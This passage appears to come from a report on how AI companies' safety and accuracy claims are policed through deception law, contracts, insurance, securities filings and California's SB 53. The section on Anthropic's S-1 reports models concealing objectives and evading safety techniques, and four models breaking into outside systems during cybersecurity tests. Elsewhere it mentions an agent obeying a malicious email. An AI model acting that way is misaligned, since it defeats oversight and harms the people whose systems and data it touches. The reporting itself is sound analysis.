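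Who sets the scope and who has the right to publish may therefore matter more to customers than who pays. Even if HireVue's auditors had been entirely honest, customers would still have received the wrong impression, because HireVue decided what the auditors examined and which sentence to quote. Buyers can protect themselves to some extent by asking for the documents supporting a certificate or report. For ISO/IEC 42001, they need the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability. For SOC 2, they need the latest Type 2 report, including the exceptions. A seller with an AIUC-1 certificate should be able to provide the latest quarterly results for the version of the agent it is selling.

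## When has a safety claim about a business product been treated as deceptive?

The law on deceptive advertising gives some protection to a buyer who relied on a misleading safety claim. Since 2024, American authorities have used that law against companies selling AI to hospitals, schools and makers of security products. Pieces Technologies, Evolv and IntelliVision all settled, so no court ruled on whether their claims were false.

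### The test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) sets out a three-part test. The seller must have said, left out or done something likely to mislead. The FTC considers how a customer acting reasonably would understand it. The point must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the claim deceived anyone.

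The FTC presumes that a claim is material if the seller states it outright or if it significantly involves health or safety. A company that advertises a low error rate to hospitals would therefore struggle to argue that the rate didn't matter to the hospitals.

If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the claim is deceptive and the seller is liable, even if only a significant minority understood it the false way. In 1972 the FTC ruled against the tyre maker Firestone, which had advertised "the safe tire". About 15% of people in a survey took this to mean that every Firestone tyre was free of defects, which no manufacturer can promise. Firestone had also claimed that one of its tyres stopped 25% quicker, although it had tested this only on one kind of wet surface. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1973.

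Small print doesn't always correct a misleading headline. The microwave oven maker Litton advertised the results of a survey of service technicians and disclosed in small print that the survey covered only Litton-authorised agencies. The FTC decided that this was not enough, but it accepted small print for a less important limit, that the technicians serviced Litton ovens and those of one other brand. An AI company that links its sales page to a system card should expect similar treatment. The link is probably enough to disclose minor test conditions, but not a condition that reverses the impression the page gives.

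The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary customers don't take seriously. "The AI your team will love" would probably count as puffery, but "Fewer than one severe error in 100,000" would not, because it is a factual claim that someone could check.

### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's policy statement on substantiation also requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reasons that anyone who states a fact about a product implies that they have grounds for it, and that customers would trust the statement less if they knew there were none. A company can therefore break the law with a claim that later turns out to be true, although the FTC says it will often not pursue a company once good evidence shows that the claim was right.

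If an advertisement says "tests prove" something, the company must have those tests. Otherwise, the amount of evidence it needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. A false claim about AI in hospitals could lead to a patient being injured, which calls for strong evidence, but gathering it takes doctors' time, which is expensive. A company that can't afford to prove a very low error rate can still advertise the higher rate that its evidence supports.

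The FTC also says that approval from a self-regulatory body does not automatically protect a company from prosecution. Presumably, an AI company whose advertisement made claims its auditors had not examined could not use a certificate as a defence either.

### When the customer is a business

The FTC writes about "consumers", but it has long brought cases over sales to small businesses and other organisations. In 2008 a federal court in Illinois rejected a leasing company's argument that such customers don't count as consumers.

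A business customer may get less protection if it is expected to know enough not to be misled. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Its example is a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors, which it would judge in light of doctors' knowledge. LexisNexis could similarly argue that lawyers know they must read a case before citing it, whatever an advertisement says about "hallucination-free" citations.

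That argument should protect a seller only on subjects the buyer knows about. A hospital doctor understands what a wrong drug dose would do to a patient, but may not know how many summaries a company would have to check to justify advertising an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

The FTC also looks closely before bringing a case over a cheap product that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller who disappoints buyers will lose the next sale. Few business AI products fit that description, because contracts can last for years and customers may never discover the most important errors.

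### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. In a press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had produced a million summaries for more than 72,000 patients in seven months, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. It said it guaranteed this rate in its contracts, and that the guarantee reflected its focus on safety.

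The release compared this rate with studies in which as many as 10% of patient records contained serious factual errors. The two figures measure different things. If a doctor records the wrong allergy and the software copies it, the summary is wrong, but the software has not hallucinated. The release also quoted a hospital executive who was encouraged by how rarely clinicians edited the summaries. That could mean that the summaries contained few errors, or that busy staff didn't look for them.

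The opening lines of the 2023 release gave Pieces' severe hallucination rate as "<.001", or less than 1 in 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports a later claim of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times lower. A hurried reader could easily take these for the same number, since they differ only by a percent sign. Pieces had said in 2023 that its error rate was improving rapidly and was on track to fall below one in a million, so it may have believed the product had improved that much. By the time of the settlement, Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries. In 5.4 million summaries, the earlier rate would allow up to 5,400 severe hallucinations, and the later one up to 54.

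The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces. In a press release announcing the settlement, the Texas Attorney General (2024) stated that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to the company in real time. Paxton's office alleged that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. The press release gives no error rate of its own, so the allegation is no easier for outsiders to check than the advertisement was.

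Paxton used a state law against deceptive trade practices, and Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* emphasises that he did so even though Pieces sold to businesses. Large hospitals generally can't sue under this law because it does not count a business with assets of $25 million or more as a consumer, but the attorney general can still act in the public interest.

Pieces and Texas signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise to follow the law. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the agreement lasts five years and includes no financial penalty. When Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must clearly disclose what the measure means and how it calculated the result. It must also give customers documents that describe the data or models used to train its products, their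 intended uses, their known or reasonably knowable risks, and the kinds of misuse that make errors or harm more likely.

Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and says it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement. In a statement published in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and deals only with how it reported hallucination rates. That may describe the agreement accurately, but Pieces itself had connected the two subjects when it advertised its hallucination guarantee as evidence of its focus on safety.

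### How many summaries Pieces would have to check

If severe hallucinations occur independently at a rate p, then, as with repeated attacks on an AI agent, the chance that n randomly chosen summaries contain none is (1 − p)^n. To support a claim that the rate is below p with 95% confidence, a company has to check enough summaries that a product with a rate of p would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

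(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n has to be at least about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the company must check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If it finds any, it needs a larger sample.

| Severe hallucinations found | Checks needed to support "below 1 in 1,000" | Checks needed to support "below 1 in 100,000" |
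|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 |

A determined company could therefore have substantiated the 2023 claim, but substantiating the later one would have taken about 100 times as much work. A company that checked 10,000 summaries and found no errors could conclude only that the error rate was probably below 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate Pieces advertised.

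Pieces had produced enough summaries for the larger test, but getting people to check them would have been difficult. Clinical Trials Arena reported on a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the AI company Mendel, in which a clinician took an average of 92 minutes to check one AI summary of about 500 words. At that speed, one clinician working full time would need more than 200 years to check 300,000 summaries. Pieces' summaries are about 100 words long, according to Hospital Management. If each took a fifth of the time to check, the job would still take roughly 50 years, and probably longer, because the clinician also has to read the patient's record.

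Software could reduce the work by selecting suspicious summaries for people to read. But the company would need to know how many severe errors the software missed, which would require people to check a large sample of the summaries the software passed.

Human checkers miss errors too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three when a study finds no cases of harm, but also advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If Pieces' reviewers noticed only half of the severe errors, the company would have to check 600,000 summaries without finding a severe error. A lack of complaints from hospitals would be much weaker evidence, because nurses and doctors use the summaries to avoid reading the full record.

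The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the summaries customers will receive. If most of the sample came from surgical wards, the company would have learned little about the error rate in intensive care. A new version of the software could have a different error rate, so the company would have to repeat some of the checking.

None of this proves that the advertised rate was wrong. Pieces may have had evidence that it did not publish, and Texas did not publish any evidence it had found. But before signing a contract, a hospital that knew the rule of three could have asked how many summaries people had checked and how the company had chosen them.

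### Who decides what is severe

Pieces claimed that its software made fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries. This excluded less serious errors, and the company had developed the severity scale itself. Suppose reviewers check 300,000 summaries and find 60 false statements. If the company classes two of them as severe, the observed rate is 0.7 per 100,000, which seems to fit the claim. If the hospital's doctors would class 12 of the same 60 as severe, the rate is 4 per 100,000.

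Doctors may not agree with one another either. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians in Belgium, nearly all of them doctors, graded the same 30 AI summaries of hospital letters. The typical agreement between two graders was 0.36, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least about medication, where they also reported the most hallucinations. The clinicians were judging another company's model and did not rate severity. Rating severity requires more judgement than deciding whether a statement is correct.

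The most common error in that study was missing information. A summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy could be as dangerous as one that invents a drug, but a hallucination rate might not include the omission. A hospital would need to know whether the advertised rate includes omissions before comparing it with its own staff's mistakes.

In its defence, Pieces said that the industry had no common scale for the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries, and that it had spent several years building one. The company deserves some credit for this, since counting a misspelled name the same as a wrong diagnosis would be less useful. But without a common scale, customers could not tell what "severe" meant, so Pieces had more reason to publish its definition alongside the number, as the settlement now requires.

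### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It advertised that its AI detected weapons while ignoring harmless items such as keys and phones, and that the system was faster and cheaper to staff than metal detectors. In a complaint filed in federal court in November 2024, the FTC alleged that these claims were false or unsupported. The FTC said that scanners in schools had missed weapons and stopped students over laptops. In October 2022, a student brought a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student with it.

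We can't tell from one stabbing how often the scanners failed. A claim about accuracy needs two figures, the share of weapons the scanner finds and the share of harmless visitors it stops. If the operator makes the scanner more sensitive, it finds more knives but also stops more students with laptops. A seller could truthfully quote the detection rate from a high setting and the false alarm rate from a low one, although no school could have both at once. Useful evidence would give both rates at the setting a school would use.

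Evolv agreed to a court order that bans it from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, speed and staffing costs. It also had to let some school customers cancel their contracts, which often ran for several years. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The company said the case was about its past marketing, not whether its system was useful. For a school that no longer trusted the scanners, the right to cancel was probably worth more than a fine paid to the government.

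### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

IntelliVision sold face recognition software for use in products such as home security systems. It advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was among the most accurate on the market, and had been trained on millions of faces. In a complaint announced in December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people and then created variations of those images. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had found that the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that a photograph or video could not fool the system.

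"Zero bias" is even harder to support than a rate of 1 in 100,000. No finite test can show that two groups have exactly the same error rate. The company would also first have to decide which errors to compare, because face recognition software can match two different people or fail to match two pictures of the same person. Two groups could have the same rate of the first error but different rates of the second.

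Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, supported the case but wrote separately about this ambiguity. He did not want the FTC to decide that equal error rates were the only correct meaning of "unbiased". But IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, so he thought it needed evidence for every reasonable one. The same reasoning would apply to Pieces and "severe", and to any AI company that advertises a "safe" model without saying which harms it means.

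The FTC finalised its order against IntelliVision in January 2025. Under the order, the company may not misrepresent the software's accuracy, its performance across groups or its resistance to fake images, and must have competent testing before making such claims. The company paid no money and did not admit wrongdoing.

The FTC also treated a claim by Workado as deceptive. The company advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but the tool was only 53% accurate in an independent test on general writing.

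### What a settlement establishes

A settlement binds a company without proving that it did what the authorities alleged. Companies often settle because a trial would cost more, last for years and keep the allegation in the news. They may also settle because the allegation is true and they want to avoid a judgment. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason mattered most.

Evolv agreed to its order, and a judge approved it without hearing witnesses or deciding who was right. IntelliVision and Workado settled directly with the FTC, and Pieces settled with Texas. It is therefore accurate to say that the FTC accused IntelliVision of making unsupported claims, but not that a court found it had. In Firestone's case, the FTC heard evidence, reached a decision and successfully defended it on appeal.

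The case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, shows how little a settlement can prove. In September 2024 the FTC included it in Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases about AI and deception. One Rytr feature wrote customer reviews, and some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The FTC alleged that the feature gave people the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr agreed to stop offering it, and the order became final that December over the objections of Ferguson and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak.

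A year later, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported the decision on December 22. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador wrote that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing, that it knew its customers were using the reviews to deceive people, or even that anyone had published the reviews. The tool also had honest uses, such as writing a first draft for a real customer to edit.

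The FTC's leadership had changed in that year, with no change in the law. In July 2025 the White House had told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or remove any that unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy, the order against Rytr was the first the FTC set aside under this policy. The review covers all of the agency's final orders, so other AI companies could ask for the same treatment.

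### Enforcement in 2026

The Rytr decision probably does little to protect companies that exaggerate what their own products can do. Rytr was accused of supplying a tool that customers might misuse, while Pieces, Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado were accused over their own advertising. When the FTC set the Rytr order aside, it said that it would continue to hold companies accountable if they "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". It cited DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and settled a case from the same group of five. Ferguson's support for the IntelliVision case also suggests that the current FTC accepts the ordinary rules on accuracy claims. But the agency has limited staff, and it is unclear how many cases it will bring.

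States can act when the FTC doesn't, as Texas did. Alston & Bird describes a December 2025 White House executive order on overriding state AI laws. The order should matter less for cases like Pieces', because Texas relied on a general law against deception that applies to sellers of cars or furniture too. An executive order also can't repeal a state law by itself.

Companies also face private lawsuits over their AI claims. CEB's *AI Washing*, a 2026 guide for California lawyers, divides these into investor cases under securities law and consumer protection cases. In one consumer case, Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement over advertised AI features that its iPhones did not yet have, again without admitting wrongdoing. The guide warns that an advertised accuracy rate can mislead if it comes from a narrow internal test but seems to describe ordinary use. It also tells lawyers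 to compare a company's website, demonstrations, contracts and sales scripts, because a careful disclaimer in one may not correct a false impression created by another.

### British rules on selling AI to businesses

Britain has rules specifically for advertising to businesses. The Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 ban advertisements that are likely to deceive the traders they address and affect what those traders buy. Britain's advertising code also requires sellers to have evidence for objective claims about AI, although the body that enforces the code is mainly a self-regulator.

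A seller who lies to a business customer may also commit a crime. Hogan Lovells' *AI-washing* gives the example of a company that exaggerates what its AI payroll or document review system can do when bidding for a private contract. This could be fraud even if the company never published the claim. Since September 2025, a large organisation can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee or sales partner commits it for the organisation's benefit. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable prevention procedures, but Hogan Lovells doubts that a generic anti-fraud policy would be enough.

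Fraud is much harder to prove than a lack of substantiation. A British prosecutor would have to show that the seller was dishonest, so a salesperson who sincerely repeated a bad accuracy figure would probably not be guilty. Under the American rule, the company could be liable just for publishing the figure without good evidence.

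## What can AI developers be held to in contracts, prospectuses and statutes?

A business customer can enforce a contract itself, but it may wait years for a regulator to act on a misleading advertisement. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, the document a company must give them before it sells shares to the public. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for certain false statements about catastrophic risk.

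Anthropic and OpenAI write much more cautiously in legal documents than in sales material. In their standard contracts, they promise a fair amount about how they handle a customer's data but almost nothing about whether the model's answers are right.

### What customers get in writing

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provides the company's services and their outputs "as is", and disclaims any promise that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. The customer must decide whether an answer suits its purpose and whether a person should review it before using it. The customer must also warn its own users to check factual statements before relying on them, so a retailer that puts a Claude chatbot on its website has to give shoppers that warning.

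Kate Jensen's sales pitch was that customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, which can be true even if it sometimes makes mistakes. But a customer can't enforce that pitch, because under Anthropic's terms the contract and the documents it incorporates are the "entire understanding" between the two sides. Those documents include the usage policy, the data processing addendum and the price list, but the terms don't name the sales page or the system card. If a model did worse than either of them suggested, the customer would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken the contract.

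OpenAI promises slightly more. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, it warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which it defines as the documentation it gives customers or makes public. A customer could argue that this includes system cards. Even then, a card describes how a model did in a particular test, so OpenAI would probably breach this warranty if it had misreported the test, but not if the customer's own agent failed more often than the one tested. The agreement also makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether outputs are accurate.

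Even this limited warranty seems unusual in AI contracts. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, reported in 2025 that 17% of the AI contracts it had reviewed included a promise that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for online software generally. It also found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while 38% capped the customer's.

Some of OpenAI's products have names that suggest more than the terms support. The company sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, but its *Service terms* (2026) tell customers always to verify the information and not to rely mainly on it when making decisions about a patient. Another clause states that OpenAI doesn't intend its services for diagnosing or treating patients. A hospital might still find the product useful for paperwork, but its executives should know about that clause before planning anything more ambitious.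 ChatGPT for Financial Services is likewise "for informational purposes only".

The terms for agents matter most to a business that wants AI to act for it. OpenAI's customers decide what access and instructions to give its agents, and they are responsible for supervising the agents and for any actions or purchases the agents make. If an agent followed instructions in a malicious email and paid a stranger, the customer would normally bear the loss.

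| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of outputs | No promise | No promise |
| Product matches its documentation | No promise | Promised |
| Training on customers' data | Not allowed | Only if the customer agrees |
| Outside audit reports | Not mentioned in the main terms | On request, once a year |
| Third parties' intellectual property claims | Anthropic defends the customer, with no cap | OpenAI defends the customer, with no cap |
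| Limit on most other damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary of the version dated January 1, 2026, indicates that OpenAI has kept the 12-month limit and the protection against intellectual property claims.

The limit can be very low for a new customer. Suppose a business has paid $5,000 a month for four months when its agent sends $400,000 to a fraudster. Even if the business proved that the developer had broken the contract, it could normally recover no more than $20,000. Both companies also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. OpenAI lifts that exclusion if it fails to follow its own security measures, so a customer whose data leaked as a result could claim for indirect losses too, but the 12-month limit would still apply.

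Ordinary business software comes with similar disclaimers, so these terms don't show that either developer expects its models to fail. A developer also doesn't know whether a customer will use an answer in a birthday message or on a medicine label, and it charges the same price for both. If it promised that every answer was correct, it would in effect be insuring every customer's business for a few cents a question. Developers can make promises about data because they control how they handle it. Anthropic can choose not to train on a customer's files, but it can't ensure that Claude never misreads one.

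The argument is weaker when a company advertises a specific result. A company that has measured an error rate well enough to advertise it should be able to promise a similar rate for a defined task, perhaps with some allowance for chance variation.

Anthropic and OpenAI do accept open-ended liability for one kind of harm, copyright infringement by their models' output. If someone sues a customer over this, the developer will defend the case and pay any damages. Customers wanted this protection, and sellers followed one another in offering it. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party* reports that Anthropic added it near the end of 2023, after Microsoft, Adobe, Google and others. Every provider attached exceptions. Anthropic doesn't cover claims arising from combining its outputs with other companies' technology, which could matter a great deal to a business that builds its own product on Claude.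 OpenAI's protection doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

A large buyer can get better terms. In a version of the agreement for American federal agencies, OpenAI removes the customer's duty to cover OpenAI's losses when third parties sue. It also states that the liability limit doesn't apply to fraud, or to injury or death caused by negligence. Federal law restricts the open-ended promises agencies can make to suppliers, so bargaining doesn't fully explain these changes. But OpenAI can do business on other terms, and a large bank could ask for some of the same changes.

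The standard terms also can't protect a developer that lies. American customers of both companies contract under Californian law, which generally lets a customer sue for fraud over statements made before signing, even if the contract is described as the whole agreement. In 2025 the California Supreme Court ruled that a company can't use a contract to limit damages for harm it caused wilfully. Proving fraud is difficult, though, and the customer would usually have to do so in private arbitration, so other buyers might never hear about the case.

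The business remains answerable to its own customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. An airline in that position could try to recover the money from its AI supplier, but under terms like Anthropic's or OpenAI's it would probably get nothing, because the supplier never promised that the answers would be right.

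### Guarantees and insurance

A performance guarantee makes the seller pay if its claim is wrong. Suppose a company charges $10,000 a month for software that processes 50,000 invoices a month. It advertises an error rate of 0.1%, or 50 errors a month, and agrees to pay the customer $100 for each error above 50.

If the true rate is 0.1% and errors are independent, some months will have more than 50 errors by chance. The excess averages about three errors a month, so the guarantee costs the seller around $280 a month. If the true rate is 0.5%, the seller will average 250 errors and owe about $20,000 a month, twice what it charges. A seller that knew its rate was that high wouldn't offer the guarantee. The customer can therefore infer from the offer that the seller doesn't expect such a rate, without having to understand the seller's tests.

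The value of a guarantee depends on its terms. A seller that counts its own errors has a reason to undercount them. The two sides also need to define an error in advance, as the dispute over Pieces' "severe" hallucinations showed. Pieces said its contracts guaranteed its hallucination rate, but it did not say publicly what it would owe a hospital if it missed the target. If the only remedy was a small discount, the guarantee was weak evidence that the rate was accurate.

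Errors that share a cause are a bigger problem for the seller. One bad software update could produce thousands of errors for every customer at once, and a small company that had guaranteed its results might go bankrupt before it paid. Insurance can solve this. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured AI companies' performance guarantees since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that covers losses when an AI tool performs much worse than in an initial assessment.

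An insurer that will pay for a product's failures has good reason to test it properly before setting a price. A buyer usually can't see the insurer's tests, but it can ask whether anyone has insured the product, for how much, and what the policy excludes. A low limit or many exclusions may mean that the insurer had doubts, or that the seller didn't want to pay for more cover.

Insurers don't yet agree on whether they can price AI risks. In late 2025, some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A company that relies on its existing insurance to cover an AI agent's mistakes should check whether its policy still covers them.

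Insurance also works much better for invoice errors than for disasters, because insurers can collect data on invoice errors and spread the losses across many customers. They can't do either for AI-assisted biological attacks, and a single attack could cost more than they could pay. Anthropic told investors in October that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

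### What Anthropic told investors

That warning comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26 so that it could sell shares to the public. The SEC doesn't check that such a filing is true, but few other documents expose a company to so much liability for careless errors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can recover losses if the final version is materially false or leaves out something important that it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

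Anthropic's IPO filing lists risk factors, which are the reasons an investor might lose money. In *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and admits that competition to build the best models could push capabilities to "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

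The warnings about measurement are the most relevant to safety claims. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. The company says its ability to measure how well its models follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Its models also write a growing share of its code and carry out more of its safety research, so a model with hidden aims could undermine the work meant to detect it.

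Anthropic says on its sales page that it tests models "to ensure they meet" its standards. That may be accurate, but a customer who reads only the sales page won't learn what an investor now knows, that the tests could become less reliable. The information is material to both. A bank about to give an agent access to its payment system would want to know whether the developer expects to be able to detect bad behaviour in next year's model.

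Anthropic also lists past incidents. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Mills, one model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

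Companies have a strong legal reason to disclose harms that have already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook, partly because Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse people's data when it allegedly knew they already had. A company that warns that its models "could" break into real systems takes the same risk if some already have.

In the filing, Anthropic also warns that its dispute with the US government could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic and the government were still in court over a related order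 in the autumn.

Ramp's economist had suggested that the same dispute made Claude fashionable. Both effects could be real, since a start-up might admire the company for refusing while a defence contractor worries about losing government work. But risk factors list what could go wrong, so investors are unlikely to find the benefits of a dispute there.

### Whether the filing plays down the danger

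Mills calls the filing "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes nearly the opposite, that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In Mowshowitz's reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats getting models to follow human intentions as a mostly routine problem. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

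The two writers are comparing the filing with different things. It is extraordinary next to other companies' filings but restrained next to what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A warning that AI "could" pose an existential risk is consistent with that estimate, but also with a probability of one in a million. An investor who believed Amodei's estimate would hardly treat the risk as just another item on a list with competition and computing costs.

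Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Many researchers think this process is one of the most likely ways for people to lose control of AI. If Mowshowitz is right about the plan, the restrained wording matters more, because the risk comes largely from what investors are being asked to fund.

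Anthropic might reply that a prospectus is the wrong place to discuss extinction. The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. Disclosure rules offer no settled way to describe a catastrophe that kills everyone, and no one would be left to claim damages. But the site also notes that understating the danger carries its own risk, because a senior Anthropic researcher has publicly described the danger in stronger terms, and an investor's lawyer could compare the two statements.

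Lawyers also shape risk factors to limit liability. An investor who loses money on a risk that the company clearly described will have trouble claiming to have been misled, so the company has much more reason to add warnings than to remove them. The SEC tries to discourage this by requiring a summary when the risk factors run to more than 15 pages; Anthropic's run to more than 90. A company may include the same warning out of candour or to protect itself, so readers can infer very little from the length of the list about how worried the company is.

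A better indication is whether a warning reveals information that could harm the company. Any AI company could copy the sentence about existential risk, but the account of a model stealing credentials concerns something that happened at Anthropic and could put off customers. The admission that measuring a model's intentions may become harder could also put them off.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers harms only as risks to Anthropic. The company mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions that workers may lose skills they no longer practise. A hospital that adopts Claude would care about both. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School and creator of a register of AI harms, proposes a second document on the risks to everyone else. Customers would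 find this useful, but a company that published it voluntarily would give its opponents evidence. Anthropic already warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

### Lawsuits by investors

Few investors have sued over AI so far, and most of their suits concern what a product can do rather than how safe it is. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, cites data from the consulting firm Secretariat showing 51 AI-related securities class actions in the United States in the past five years. In a significant majority of them, investors alleged that a company had overstated its AI capabilities. Investors file roughly 200 federal securities class actions of all kinds each year, so about one in twenty is related to AI.

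Weiner, who leads a large law firm's securities litigation practice, thinks the disputes have become more subtle. Early cases often involved allegations that the advertised AI didn't exist. In March 2024, for example, the SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over AI claims that it said they couldn't support. They settled for $400,000 in total. In newer suits, plaintiffs often accept that the AI exists but question whether it makes any real difference to the business. Investors sued Innodata, a data engineering company, after its share price fell 30% when a short seller accused it in early 2024 of exaggerating the role of AI in its business. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so their accusations need checking too.

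Once shares are trading, most investors who sue over misleading statements have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, so these suits are much harder to win than suits under section 11. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over vague language, such as a commitment to responsibility, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by replacing a measurable safety claim with a vague one.

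Specific safety claims can still lead to large settlements. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about its 737 MAX. After the first of two fatal crashes, the company issued a press release assuring the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". By then, an internal review had identified a flight control system as a safety issue. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges. An AI company could face a similar case if it called its model the safest available while its own testers were reporting a serious problem, even if it wrote the claim for customers, because investors read those claims too.

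### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to capture only the most powerful models. Its strictest rules are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

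The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks.

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed types, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

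Most claims to business customers fall outside SB 53's ban. A developer that invented a hallucination rate or promised that its agent never leaked data could be breaking advertising law, but probably not SB 53. SB 53 could apply if its sales staff told a drug company that outside experts had found no way to get weapons advice from the model, when the experts had found several. The ban isn't limited to official reports, so it could cover a sales presentation as well as a system card.

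A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A sales director who sincerely repeated a claim without checking it would have acted in good faith, but the state could argue that it was unreasonable not to ask the testers. But a developer that estimated a risk carefully and turned out to be wrong should be exempt. Without this exception, companies would have a strong reason not to publish any estimates, since nobody can be sure about the risks of a new model.

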